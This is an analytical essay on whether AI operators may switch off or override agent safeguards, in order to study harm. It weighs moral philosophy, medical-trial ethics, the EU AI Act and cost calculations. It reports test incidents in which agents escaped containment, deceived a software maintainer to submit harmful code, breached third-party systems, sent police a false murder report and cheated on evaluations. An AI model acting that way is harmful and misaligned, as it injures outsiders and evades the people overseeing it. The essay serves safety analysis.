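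A simulated task can include consequences that a test would otherwise lack. If an agent deletes a simulated database, the tester can count the lost rows. But the loss is lasting only if there is no backup and no colleague would notice in time. The designer of the simulation decides both, so any finding about lasting loss depends on the designer's guesses.

A holdout in real sessions would replace that guess with observations. Anthropic's two accounts of auto mode do not describe one, but the company may have run one without publishing it.

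### Filters off at the AI Security Institute

Testers who measure a model's hacking ability have a good reason to remove protections, because if a filter stops an attack, nobody finds out whether the attack would have worked. Developers therefore let AISI switch off their cyber classifiers, which are filters that prevent people from misusing a model for hacking. These filters differ from auto mode, which looks for actions that the user did not authorise, and AISI wanted to measure the models rather than the filters. But it still withheld a protection to learn something, and outsiders bore some of the risk.

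AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which each agent had to get through a simulated computer network to a protected piece of data. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models to compare a new simulated network with an existing one. It switched off the filters and gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations, 19 times in all. Mythos 5, which Anthropic has released only to selected partners, took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their combined 44 runs. These proportions are a poor guide to how often such actions would happen elsewhere. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and the runs were not independent because some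 agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

In the most serious case, an agent used deception to try to get harmful code accepted into a public software project. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. A project maintainer rejected the code. AISI could not have asked these people for permission beforehand because it did not expect the agents to approach them.

The activity began on 25 July 2026. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and within an hour AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. The team found the problem through general security monitoring because AISI had no live monitoring of the test itself.

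AISI found no resulting harm, although it acknowledged that some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. The technical report, as quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026), qualified this finding with "to the best of our knowledge". In October AISI (2026) said without that qualifier that the agents had caused no real-world harm. AISI ran the test itself, and in August it said that it intended to work with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, on an independent review.

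If a filter had blocked all 19 actions, its operator could have announced 19 attacks prevented. The actions went ahead, and AISI could not find anyone they had harmed. A count of blocked actions can therefore overstate the harm prevented. This does not show that the filters were unnecessary, because every run had them off and there were no filtered runs to compare. Even if the 19 actions had been independent, finding no harm among them would be compatible with a harm rate of about 15%. The good outcome also depended on strangers. The maintainer was vigilant, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

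Real people also had to deal with an agent that was deceiving them. AISI worked with GitHub, the website that hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests for about two months, which delayed the kind of findings it exists to produce.

### An old judgement about risk

AISI removed two protections, the model's filter and the limits on internet access. Only removing the filter was clearly necessary, because nobody can measure a model's full hacking ability with it on. Open internet access made the test more realistic, since a human attacker would have it, but the agents could probably have downloaded their tools through a connection limited to approved sites. AISI already used such limits in all its other evaluations. It has since decided to add them to its cyber tests, which it expects to remain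 realistic enough. London's requirement that researchers remove any risk their question does not need would have supported the same change before the test.

AISI admitted that it had judged open access acceptable for earlier generations of models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as the models improved. The judgement may have been right when AISI made it, since a less capable agent could do little harm with an internet connection. AISI also writes that it had not been clear that a model with alignment training needed an explicit instruction to leave outsiders alone.

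There were warnings in the week before. On 21 July, according to AISI's summary, the institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The same day, OpenAI disclosed that agents in one of its tests had broken into another company's systems. Cheating on a test is much less serious than deceiving a stranger, and four days is not long to redesign an evaluation, but it is long enough to postpone one. In a medical trial, a data monitoring committee meets on dates the researchers set in advance, so somebody has to review the trial even when nobody is worried. AISI's account does not describe a similar scheduled review of its decision on internet access.

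AISI also found that some task instructions had been wrong, so the agent had reason to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Impossible tasks may push agents towards forbidden methods, but some agents used such methods even with correct instructions. An ethical review of the planned test would not have caught mistakes like these in the instructions. AISI is adding checks that each task is correctly specified and has a permitted solution.

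In August, AISI promised to control internet access more tightly, to monitor evaluations as they run so that it can block an action in time, and to design tests on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its task. On 1 October, it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three changes and could resume most of its evaluations.

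### Learning from the incident in simulation

AISI's follow-up research shows how much it could learn without putting anyone at risk. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulation. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 frequently claimed, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently went ahead in situations where, if asked, it said that doing so would harm real people.

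The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that the researchers repeatedly edited the model's summary of events to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the rate of attacks did not fall. A warning in the original instructions might therefore have achieved little, though telling a model a fact is different from forbidding an action. The finding supports AISI's conclusion that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves.

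Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of its replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from several companies, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

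In July, the agent treated real people as unreal in its reasoning, and its misbehaviour still reached them. This weakens a common objection to testing safeguards on simulated tasks, that an agent may misbehave only because it reasons that the situation is unreal, so the test would exaggerate the danger. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model mentions the simulation in its reasoning.

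According to The Indian Express, Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. Anthropic could support that claim by running the recorded actions through those systems and publishing the results, which would put nobody at risk. The recordings would be unusually informative because the outcome of each action is already known.

### Deliberate exposure and escape

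AISI chose to give its agents open internet access, so it could weigh the risk beforehand, even if it relied on an old estimate. In other tests in 2026, agents reached outsiders in ways their operators had not chosen.

OpenAI deliberately reduced the safeguards on several models for a cybersecurity evaluation, but it did not mean the models to reach other companies. They exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, gained internet access and entered third-party systems. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* identifies one victim as Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and reports that the models accessed its production database. The decision to lower the safeguards relied on a barrier that failed. An operator who withholds one protection because another will contain the damage has to allow for both being weaker than expected.

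In a separate incident, four versions of Anthropic's Claude models breached third-party systems, according to ITPro. Anthropic began reviewing its models' activity in July. UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, describes agents that exploited websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, while searching for information. One agent sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a murder. Anthropic attributed the behaviour partly to training environments that may have taught its models to expect rewards for finding loopholes. It has cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations of its agents until it is confident that it can control and track what they do.

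## Is letting a flagged action through worse than having no safeguard?

When the AI Security Institute switched off its filters, nobody there knew what the agents would try. An operator who overrides a safeguard knows more, because the safeguard has already flagged a specific command as harmful. Three imaginary companies that sell coding agents show why this might matter. The unguarded company has never installed a safeguard. The session company has one but switches it off in a random 1% of sessions, chosen before the user types anything. The override company keeps its safeguard on in every session but lets a random 1% of flagged commands run.

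Suppose one session in 50 contains a command that a safeguard would flag, and 4% of those commands cause a lasting loss, as in the invented example of 1,000 blocked actions. The unguarded company runs 50,000 sessions a month and the other two run 5 million each. At each company, about 1,000 such commands go ahead every month and about 40 cause a lasting loss. The three companies are equal if only expected losses count, but they differ in the risk to a single user and in what the company knows when it withholds the safeguard.

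| Company | Risk of a lasting loss to any user before a session | Risk to the affected user once the company withholds the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Unguarded | 8 in 10,000 | 8 in 10,000 |
| Session | 8 in 1,000,000 | 8 in 10,000 |
| Override | 8 in 1,000,000 | 400 in 10,000 |

Users of the unguarded company begin every session with a hundred times the risk that the other companies' users face. But only the override company goes ahead when it has a specific reason to expect that a particular user will lose something.

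### Doing harm and allowing it

Sending someone poisoned food seems much worse than failing to send food to someone who is starving, although a person dies either way. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Philippa Foot (1967) explained this by arguing that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. In one of her examples, a hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but making it will release lethal fumes into the room of a patient who cannot be moved. She thought the hospital must not make the gas, but that doctors who have only enough of a drug to save either one very ill patient or five others may let the one die.

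Foot, in *Killing and Letting Die*, later distinguished between starting or sustaining the chain of events that leads to a harm and letting it run its course. She thought it mattered less whether a person acts or refrains. A respirator that somebody had to turn on each morning would raise the same moral problems as an ordinary one. The session company therefore gains no moral advantage by writing its software to start the safeguard in only 99% of sessions and claiming that it merely did nothing in the rest.

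Foot's distinction seems to put all three companies on the side of doing harm, because each sells the agent that issues the harmful command and so helped to start the chain of events. If a firm sold only a safeguard for other companies' agents, it would be removing an obstacle to a danger somebody else had created when it overrode a flag, which Foot counted as allowing harm. These classifications are uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports that the philosopher Fiona Woollard thinks whether people who design and use machines do or allow harm depends partly on norms that nobody has yet established.

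Warren Quinn, who shared Foot's view that negative duties are stricter, proposed a different test in *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences* (1989). In his example, a passenger on a train sees someone tied to the track ahead and could stop the train, but doesn't, because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn thought the passenger kills the person, since the train is doing what he wants. If he had failed to stop it for some other reason, and would not have minded someone else stopping it, he would only have let the person die.

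This test separates the companies better. Both companies that run experiments need some commands to go ahead unblocked, so an employee who quietly restored the safeguard would spoil the measurement. In this respect, the companies are like the passenger who wants the train to keep moving. The company with no safeguard may have left it out to save money, in which case it would be glad if a user stopped a bad deletion. But if it left the safeguard out because blocks annoy customers, it also wants the commands to go through.

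Neither experiment aims at a loss. Foot considered a case in which someone lets a beggar starve so that researchers can use his body, and thought this probably violated the stricter duty even though nobody attacked him. The override company's data would be just as useful if every command it let through turned out to be harmless. Its losses are more like the fumes in Foot's hospital case, a side effect of making a useful gas. That is a weak defence, because Foot condemned making the gas as well.

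Every holdout removes a barrier to harm, and both theories have trouble with such removals. Suppose a firefighter puts a net under someone who has jumped from a burning building, and the jumper's enemy pulls it away. On the usual reading of Foot, the enemy merely allows the death, which is hard to believe. Quinn treats every such removal as doing harm, so he has to say that a doctor who takes a respirator from one patient to save five others does harm, though most people would say that the doctor lets the patient die.

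### Withdrawing a protection that one provided

In *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid*, McMahan (1993) tried to explain the difference between these cases. If the firefighter moves her own net to catch five other people, she seems only to let the first jumper die, whereas the enemy kills him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McMahan's explanation is that someone who removes a protection merely allows the harm if she provided the protection herself and it either needs more from her or has not yet begun to work.

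The session company meets both conditions, because it provided the safeguard and withdraws it before there is anything for it to stop. The override company also provided its safeguard, but that safeguard has already blocked the command, which will stay blocked unless the company releases it. By McMahan's criteria, releasing the command counts as doing harm. The unguarded company has not withdrawn any safeguard.

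This difference may come only from the way people describe the cases. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between treatment plans for a disease expected to kill 600. When they described one plan as saving 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble. When they described the same plan to others as one under which 400 people would die, 22% chose it. Similarly, a released command looks like a loss and a session without a safeguard looks like a missing benefit, although the user's file is gone in both. Frances Kamm, a philosopher who defends the distinction between doing and allowing harm, replies that it holds even when everybody faces a loss. For example, a driver may not run over one healthy person to get five others to hospital in time for an antidote. Her reply supports the distinction in general, but it doesn't show whether an override counts as doing harm or allowing it.

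McMahan's criteria also have trouble with a gallows, where an innocent man stands on a trapdoor with a noose around his neck. If the person who pulls the lever owns the trapdoor, McMahan may have to say that this person merely lets the man die. Samuel Rickless, who defends Foot on barriers, avoids this result by pointing out that no threat existed until somebody pulled the lever. A similar point counts against the session company, because it supplied the dangerous agent as well as the safeguard, whereas the firefighter did not light the fire. It makes sense to be lenient towards rescuers who stop helping, but the company is only partly a rescuer because it sells the agent.

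Users may have a claim to the safeguard, too. Matthew Hanser argues that preventing a rescue is worse than merely allowing harm if the thing the victim needed belonged to someone other than the person preventing the rescue. A customer who pays for an agent with a safeguard can argue that the company no longer has the right to withhold it. She may also have relied on it, giving the agent access to valuable data only because she believed the safeguard was on, whereas the man in the burning building jumped before there was a net. If a company has no safeguard and tells its customers so, they can at least keep the agent away from such data. That is probably a better precaution than reading every command, since Anthropic's testers approved many dangerous ones.

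The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, replying to Foot in 1967, asked who could complain about how doctors used the scarce drug. She thought that if they gave the whole supply to one patient, they would wrong none of the other five. If they left it unused, they would wrong all six: "It was there, ready to supply human need, and human need was not supplied." The override company likewise leaves an available safeguard unused. Leaving this user unprotected doesn't protect anyone else at that moment, so the company can justify the omission only by what it learns.

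The company's best argument is that the knowledge will protect future users from its own agents. In another of Foot's examples, the driver of a runaway tram must hit either five people or one, and should steer towards the one. If the company's agents are going to harm somebody, perhaps it too should choose the course with the fewest victims. But the driver has to hit someone, while the company can keep blocking flagged commands, limit what its agents can access, and look for another way to get that knowledge.

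A related case suggests how much it should matter that the company helped create the danger. Someone poisoned a teapot this morning and can still warn the person who will drink from it this afternoon. Hanna, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, thinks the poisoner must give the warning even if that means not saving five strangers from drowning, but may not run over an unconscious man to deliver it. On this view, the duty to prevent the effects of one's past actions is stronger than the ordinary duty to rescue, but weaker than the duty not to injure anyone now. The company that has released an agent and sees it about to delete the wrong file is in much the same position as the poisoner, although it meant no harm.

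### Before anyone knows who will be hurt

The risk in the table rises from 8 in a million to 4 in 100 as the override company learns more. Contractualists disagree about which of these figures matters. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, they judge an act by whether somebody could reasonably reject the principles that permit it, and they compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. If an act carries a risk, a complaint can depend on the chance of harm beforehand (the *ex ante* view) or on the harm somebody actually suffers (the *ex post* view).

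Frick (2015) defends the ex ante view in *Contractualism and social risk*. If a vaccine greatly improves every child's chance of survival, each family can accept it beforehand, even though it is almost certain to kill a few children. If those deaths counted at full strength against the vaccine, it would be hard to justify, as would air travel and building bridges.

Frick saw that the ex ante view might permit too much. A lottery that picked a few people for fatal medical experiments could also raise everyone's chances of survival before the draw. He therefore required that a plan with several steps be justifiable to each person at every step. Once the lottery has picked someone, the researchers still have to harm that person, and they cannot justify the harm by the person's odds before the draw. Giving a vaccine requires no later step in which someone must be harmed.

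His requirement is hard for the override company to meet. It cannot rely on the 8 in a million, because it has to release the command after the flag, when this user's risk is 4 in 100. The session company has to justify a risk of 8 in 10,000 when it switches the safeguard off, and then does nothing further to that user. The unguarded company imposes the same 8 in 10,000 on everyone, and its users get no better safeguard in return, though they may save money or avoid needless blocks. The 4 in 100 is also an average, so some flagged commands are riskier. A command to delete a job with a similar name might carry about that risk, but with the command that would have killed processes on two thousand pods, the override company would be almost certain that someone was about to lose work.

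The ex ante view gives great weight to what people know. Suikkanen objects in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that it gives moral significance to irrelevant information about who the victims are. If an engineer looks up whose file the agent is about to delete, the owner is no worse off than before, yet his complaint may become much stronger. A company could exploit this by having its software flag a command, make the draw and release the command in a fraction of a second, so that no employee ever knows who is at risk. It would be strange if this design made the experiment morally better.

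*On Ex Ante Contractualism* concludes that contractualists should adopt the ex post view. On that view, each company has about 40 victims a month with equally serious losses, and when the company withheld the safeguard does not affect their complaints. But this view brings back the difficulty with vaccines and bridges. Suikkanen's own proposal counts both the harm people suffer and the risk everyone has to live with, which would make the unguarded company look worse than the other two.

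Another repair fits the agent case better. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues that a complaint should weaken only when the outcome is really a matter of chance, not when someone just doesn't know it. When the agent tries to delete a colleague's job, the job either holds a week of unsaved work or it doesn't, even if the company hasn't checked. If it does, on this view the colleague's complaint against the override company would keep almost its full strength, because the company can't weaken a complaint by refusing to check. When the session company makes its draw, nobody has yet asked the agent to do anything, so the outcome still depends much more on chance.

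Letting a single command run despite a flag is worse than letting it run because no safeguard exists. When a command is flagged, the company has a specific reason to expect harm, can prevent it with almost no effort, and has usually told the user that it will. But the company with no safeguard isn't better overall, because it exposes every session to the risk that the session company imposes on one in a hundred, and it may learn very little from the losses. If it could easily have installed a safeguard known to work, not knowing which commands were dangerous is no excuse. If nobody knows whether the safeguard prevents any loss, going without one is easier to defend, but so is the session company's experiment.

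### Who can agree to the risk?

Consent changes these judgments for the person who gives it. Quinn thought that a person's body was truly his own only if his say over it could outweigh other people's greater needs. The same say lets him accept an injury that would otherwise wrong him. A user can likewise allow the override company to risk her files, if the company tells her plainly what it may let through and she can refuse without losing the safeguard. She learns very little by clicking to accept general terms, as the dispute over Facebook's experiment showed. The company can ask her without spoiling the experiment, because it need not reveal which sessions or commands the computer has picked.

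The organisation that deploys the agent is often a different party. The arrangement is similar when researchers assign whole hospitals, schools or villages to a treatment, as in the Kenyan bed net trial. The Ottawa Statement, which Charles Weijer and colleagues published in 2012 as guidance for such trials, recommends that researchers get permission from a "gatekeeper", a person with legitimate authority over the group, when the trial may substantially affect the group's interests. It also recommends that the gatekeeper not consent on the members' behalf. An ethics committee may waive the members' consent on much the same conditions as an American review board, including minimal risk.

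An employer can agree to risk its own records and computing time. Its agreement covers part of the loss when an agent deletes a colleague's computing job, because the results usually belong to the employer. It doesn't cover the colleague's lost weekend, or the blame he gets for a missed deadline. A hospital that deploys an agent has even less authority to accept a risk to its patients.

The Ottawa Statement counts people as participants if they are meant to receive a treatment or if researchers deliberately manipulate their environment. If a company switched off the safeguard for an entire shared cluster, everyone who kept data there might be a participant. If it released one command from one user's session, the colleague would probably be a bystander. His risk could be the same in both cases, so whether anyone has to consider him shouldn't depend on the study's design.

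Medical researchers have faced this problem with treatments that protect more than the patient. In some studies of possible HIV cures, participants stop taking the drugs that suppress the virus so that researchers can see whether it returns. The drugs also prevent them from infecting other people, and in at least two such studies a participant infected a sexual partner. The participants had agreed to stop the drugs, but American research rules usually did not require their partners' consent, because the rules focus on the people being studied.

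Researchers often have to limit risks to people they cannot ask for consent. In 2017, an American panel considered whether researchers should infect volunteers with the Zika virus to help test vaccines. It advised against doing so at that stage, partly because volunteers might infect their partners and endanger a fetus. Researchers at Johns Hopkins later ran such a study with women who stayed in a research unit after infection, which protected the public more than a consent form could have.

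An agent's operator can apply the same idea to commands. A user who has agreed to the experiment may accept losing a draft from her own folder, but neither she nor her employer can consent to a fraudulent message on behalf of the stranger who receives it. The operator should therefore leave commands that reach strangers out of the draw, unless it can contain their effects some other way.

### What the EU AI Act requires

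The European Union's AI Act has specific rules on consent to real-world testing, meaning temporary tests of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Article 60, as adopted in 2024, lets companies run these tests on the high-risk uses listed in the Act's third annex, which include selecting job applicants, scoring credit and some police work. The tests must take place before the system goes on the market or into service. Companies can also test in regulatory sandboxes, which a public authority supervises.

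The company must send a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority and get its approval. If the authority does not respond within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law provides otherwise. The test may last up to six months, and the company may extend it by up to another six after notifying the authority. Qualified people must oversee the test, and the company must report serious incidents and remains liable for any damage. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

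Article 61 requires the company to get people's consent before they take part. It must first tell them the purpose and length of the test, any inconvenience it may cause, how to ask for a decision to be reversed, and that they may refuse or leave at any time without giving a reason. The company must date and document their consent and give them a copy. People who leave may ask the company to delete their personal data. Police tests are partly exempt when asking for consent would make the test impossible, but the test must then have no negative effect on the people involved.

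These articles don't cover an ordinary coding agent, because writing software is not on the list of high-risk uses. They could cover one if its maker intended it for a listed purpose, such as serving as a safety component in the water or electricity supply. Even then, Article 60 concerns tests before release, and most holdouts would involve agents already in use. The European Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendments would have extended the article to AI in regulated products such as toys, lifts and medical devices, but not to ordinary coding agents. Other laws still apply, including contract and data protection law, and the Act separately requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks.

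Where Articles 60 and 61 do apply, they require consent only from "subjects", whom the Act defines as people who participate in the test. The colleague with the deleted job and the stranger who gets a fraudulent message probably aren't subjects. The requirement that decisions be reversible would protect them better, since it limits the damage whether or not anyone has asked for their consent. A coding company could adopt that requirement voluntarily. It would need a better way to tell which actions are reversible than asking the agent, since Replit's agent was wrong about whether its deletion of a database could be reversed.

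## When would a holdout on agent safeguards be justified?

Even if everyone at risk has agreed and the damage can be undone, a holdout is justified only if the results of letting flagged actions run could change a later decision. The main decision is whether to block such actions at all.

### When a block is worth its cost

An operator should block an action when the chance of harm multiplied by the loss exceeds the cost of a wrong block. If a wrong block wastes $5 of somebody's time and a harmful action does $1,000 of damage, the operator should block any action with more than a 0.5% chance of harm. The threshold rises to 25% if the loss is a draft that somebody could rewrite for $20, and falls to five in a million if the loss is $1 million. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes the same point about defences against deepfake scams, where more false alarms may be justified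 when phoning back before a high-value transfer than when blocking routine calls.

The chance of harm has to leave out any loss that the agent would cause by another route after a block.

The harm from a wrong block is easy to underestimate. Anthropic says a wrong block in auto mode leads to "a single retry", because the agent usually finds another way to do the task, and a retry might cost only a few cents. But in the *AgentGuard* tests, the guard's intervention left harmless work unfinished in 55 of 300 runs. An operator can measure this harm by tracking what happens after each block. That puts nobody at risk, so it should come before any holdout.

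### What 200 actions would cost and teach

Suppose a safeguard flags 100,000 actions a year. Each block costs $5 and each harmful action would cost $1,000. The engineers are 80% confident that 5% of flagged actions are harmful, and think there is a 20% chance that only 0.1% are. The operator can block all flagged actions or let them all run. (All of these figures are invented.)

| Yearly cost | If 5% are harmful | If 0.1% are harmful |
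|---|---|---|
| Block every flagged action | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Let every flagged action run | $5,000,000 | $100,000 |

With these beliefs, letting everything run would cost about $4 million on average, so the operator blocks. If it learned that the true rate was 0.1%, it would stop blocking and save $400,000 a year. The chance of that is 20%, so perfect knowledge is worth $80,000 for one year's decisions. Learning that the rate was 5% would save nothing, because the operator would keep blocking.

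If the operator lets a random 200 flagged actions run, the expected share that do harm, averaged over the two possible rates, is 4.02%. That is about eight actions, and the harm costs $8,040. The operator saves $1,000 by not blocking the 200 actions, so the holdout's net cost is about $7,040.

The result is almost as useful as knowing the true rate of harm. If 5% of flagged actions are harmful, about ten of the 200 will do harm, and the chance of seeing fewer than two is about one in 2,500. If 0.1% are harmful, that chance is 98%. The operator should therefore keep blocking if it sees at least two harms and stop blocking otherwise. Allowing for the small chance of a wrong conclusion, the holdout is worth about $77,000, or 11 times what it costs.

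A stopping rule like those in medical trials makes the holdout cheaper still. The operator can end the holdout after the second harm, because that settles the decision. If the safeguard works as well as the engineers expect, this happens after about 40 actions, and two users instead of ten lose $1,000 each. The expected cost falls to about $1,300, and the decision is always the same as it would be after the full holdout. This works only if the operator finds out about each harm quickly.

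Different assumptions can make the holdout pointless. If the engineers were 99% sure of the higher rate, knowing the true rate for certain would be worth only $4,000, while the 200 actions would cost about $8,900. Like equipoise, this calculation requires real doubt to justify a test, but it measures that doubt by what it costs. If a wrong block cost five cents instead of $5, blocking would be right at either rate, so no result could change the decision.

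A holdout's result may also go out of date when the operator changes models. Zhao and colleagues gave a new model the tasks from 99 logged episodes, and it did not repeat any of the episodes exactly. If the operator replaced its model every three months, it might get only a quarter of the $80,000.

The calculation also combines losses and savings that fall on different people. Eight users lose $1,000 each, while the savings go to the operator and to everyone whose work it stops interrupting. The operator could set aside $8,040 to repay the users who lose money, as a payment company can refund a merchant. If it is unwilling to, it is hard to see why those users should pay for its research.

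### The loss that a small holdout misses

Suppose also that one flagged action in 2,000 causes a $1 million loss, perhaps by wiping out a customer's only copy of its records. This adds $100,000 to the expected cost of the same 200 actions. There is a 90% chance that none of them causes such a loss, so the operator would probably never know what it had risked.

If the operator had not thought of the large loss and ordinary harm was rare, it would probably stop blocking after seeing the holdout's results. The first $1 million loss would then come after about a week, on average, and would wipe out two and a half years of savings. If the operator did know about the large loss, it would have no reason to run the holdout, because a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing $1 million is an expected loss of $500 per action, a hundred times the cost of a block.

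Surgeons face the same problem when an operation has not yet gone badly wrong. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them of the rule of three, which says that if an event has not occurred in *n* cases, and *n* is more than 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. The rule follows because an event with probability *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of not occurring in *n* cases, and for small *p* this falls to 5% when *np* is about 3.

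After 200 cases without a $1 million loss, the upper limit on the rate of such losses is 1.5%, which is 30 times the true rate in the example. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such loss, the operator would have to let about 6,000 flagged actions run, and on average three of them would cost $1 million each.

Proving that blocks are unnecessary would take much longer. Suppose ordinary harm occurs at the lower rate, so an action costs $1 on average if it runs and $5 if the safeguard blocks it. The operator should stop blocking only if the $1 million losses add less than $4 per action, meaning they happen fewer than four times in a million actions. By the rule of three, the operator would need to see 750,000 flagged actions run without such a loss, which is seven and a half years' worth. A holdout can measure small, common harms, but the operator has to exclude commands that could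 cause very large ones.

A count of zero also depends on how carefully and how long people looked, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* points out about medical side effects. Manapat said that Stripe waited 60 days before using payment data, because a cardholder might take that long to notice a fraud. A stolen password could go unused for even longer, and the leak would then be counted as harmless in a one-week holdout.

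The rule gives an upper limit, not a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such limits can mislead people who use them to make decisions. Suppose none of the 200 actions does any harm. An operator that uses the 1.5% limit puts the expected loss at $15 per action, more than the $5 cost of a block, and goes on blocking. Zero is the best possible result, so no result of the holdout could have changed its decision. An operator that starts from the engineers' beliefs becomes almost certain of the lower rate and expects a loss of about $1. If it starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, it expects a loss of $4.95, just under the cost of a block. The operator should therefore write down its beliefs and decision rule before the holdout begins, so that it can't choose whichever interpretation suits it afterwards.

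### Learning without letting the action through

An operator can run the flagged command in a copy of the system and see what it destroys. In Zhao and colleagues' sandbox, harm predicted from saved copies was 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points too low in all four comparisons with live runs. Errors that small would not change the decision in the worked example.

The copy used for testing has to include everything that affects the result. When two agents worked in turn, the second broke the sandbox's rules in 11.5% of live runs. Testing it in a clean workspace gave 17.8%, because the first agent's changes were missing, while testing it from a copy of the handover gave almost exactly the live figure. Agents also gave up more often than predicted from the logs when their instructions mentioned the safeguard. Zhao and colleagues checked that their copies had the right files, but an agent at work also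 depends on people and outside services.

A recording of past sessions is even weaker evidence. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) notes that a fixed recording can't show how a car's actions affect what it observes next. Similarly, a recording can't show that an agent's deletion would have made a colleague phone the help desk. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) notes that test environments differ from live ones in load, network and amount of data, and can't reproduce human mistakes or another company's policy changes.

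Errors in a copy can also go unnoticed. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes a sandbox that gave agents wrong but plausible answers. Among other faults, a search that should have returned unsuitable records returned only the fifty most compliant ones, so an agent could not go out of bounds. No test failed, and the researchers found the fault only by looking for ways the sandbox might be protecting the agent. They discarded 45 runs and invalidated six more.

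The operator could hold a random 2,000 flagged commands for human review. At three minutes a command, this would take 100 hours and harm nobody. In the worked example, it might be enough to show which rate of harmful commands is right. If reviewers recognised every harmful command and wrongly condemned one harmless command in a hundred, they would report about 6% of the commands as harmful at the higher rate and about 1% at the lower one. If they caught only 13.6% of harmful commands, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, they would report 1.6% and 1.0%, which are much harder to tell apart. Tocker calls manual labelling of fraud "extremely noisy" for a similar reason.

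A reviewer with time can do better than someone clicking through requests, because he can ask who owns the job the agent wants to delete. But he still has to predict what would happen, and he may not know whether the owner would have noticed in time. Holding the action also changes the situation, since by the next morning the job may have finished or the user may have deleted it herself.

The operator could give each session one of two safeguards at random, so that every session has some protection. This is fair to users if experts disagree about which safeguard is better. It has the same weakness as the Thai AZT trial, in which every woman received the drug. The operator may learn that one safeguard allows less damage than the other, but not whether either is worth having, because if both block the same command, nobody finds out what that command would have done.

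Auto mode already provides such a comparison. Out of 10,000 ordinary actions, about 810 run because its slower stage clears them after its quick stage flags them. Anthropic could track what happened after those actions without letting any others through. This would show whether the slower stage clears too much, but it would provide no evidence about the 40 actions that both stages block.

An ordinary comparison also tests only what it was designed to test. Manapat pointed out that if a company lets payments through at random and records each one's chance of release, it can later use them to assess any number of new models or blocking thresholds.

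### Four kinds of flagged action

No single holdout rule suits every flagged action. The medical, police and internet experiments differed on five features, and the table applies these features to four classes of action.

| Class of action | Could informed experts disagree about blocking it? | Who bears the loss? | Can they agree beforehand? | Can the damage be undone? | Is there another way to learn? |
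|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed blocks of routine work | Yes | Mostly the user | Yes | Usually | Partly, by review or in a copy |
| Deletion of the user's own data | Sometimes, until somebody checks for a backup | The user, and anyone who relies on the data | The user can, for her own files | Only if a copy exists | Yes, by keeping a copy |
| Disclosure of secrets | Rarely | The user, her employer and the people described | Seldom all of them | Almost never | Yes, with fake secrets |
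| Acts against outsiders | No, if the target is clearly an outsider | Strangers | No | Often not | Yes, with simulated targets |

A holdout is easiest to defend for routine work, with the user's consent and a promise to repair any damage. For example, Anthropic's default rules make an exception for an agent that sends code to the branch it is working on, but they might block a small change to another branch of the user's own private project, even though she could undo it in a minute. Engineers could reasonably disagree about whether that block is sensible or a nuisance.

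The operator should switch off the disputed rule for a whole session rather than release single commands. Manapat explained that a fraudster whose card is refused will try again, so attempts within one checkout are not independent, and a company has to let them all through or block them all. An agent also retries, so an operator that releases one command and blocks the next learns little about what the agent would do without the rule. The operator can keep every other rule on during the session, including those against destroying data and attacking outsiders.

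Experts may disagree about a command that discards all unsaved changes to a project, because it does no harm if there are none but could destroy a week's work if there are. Checking for unsaved changes takes a second and often settles the disagreement, so random assignment is a poor substitute. Anthropic now shows auto mode whether a project has unsaved changes before auto mode judges such a command.

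If inspecting a blocked deletion doesn't show whether it would do harm, the operator could make it reversible by moving the files to a hidden store for 30 days and counting how many users ask for them back. Users would have to know that their files were recoverable, and the operator would have to protect the stored copies, but it would learn how often deletions hurt people without destroying anything. The count would miss people who noticed after the 30 days. If the operator can't keep a copy, it should not let the deletion go ahead.

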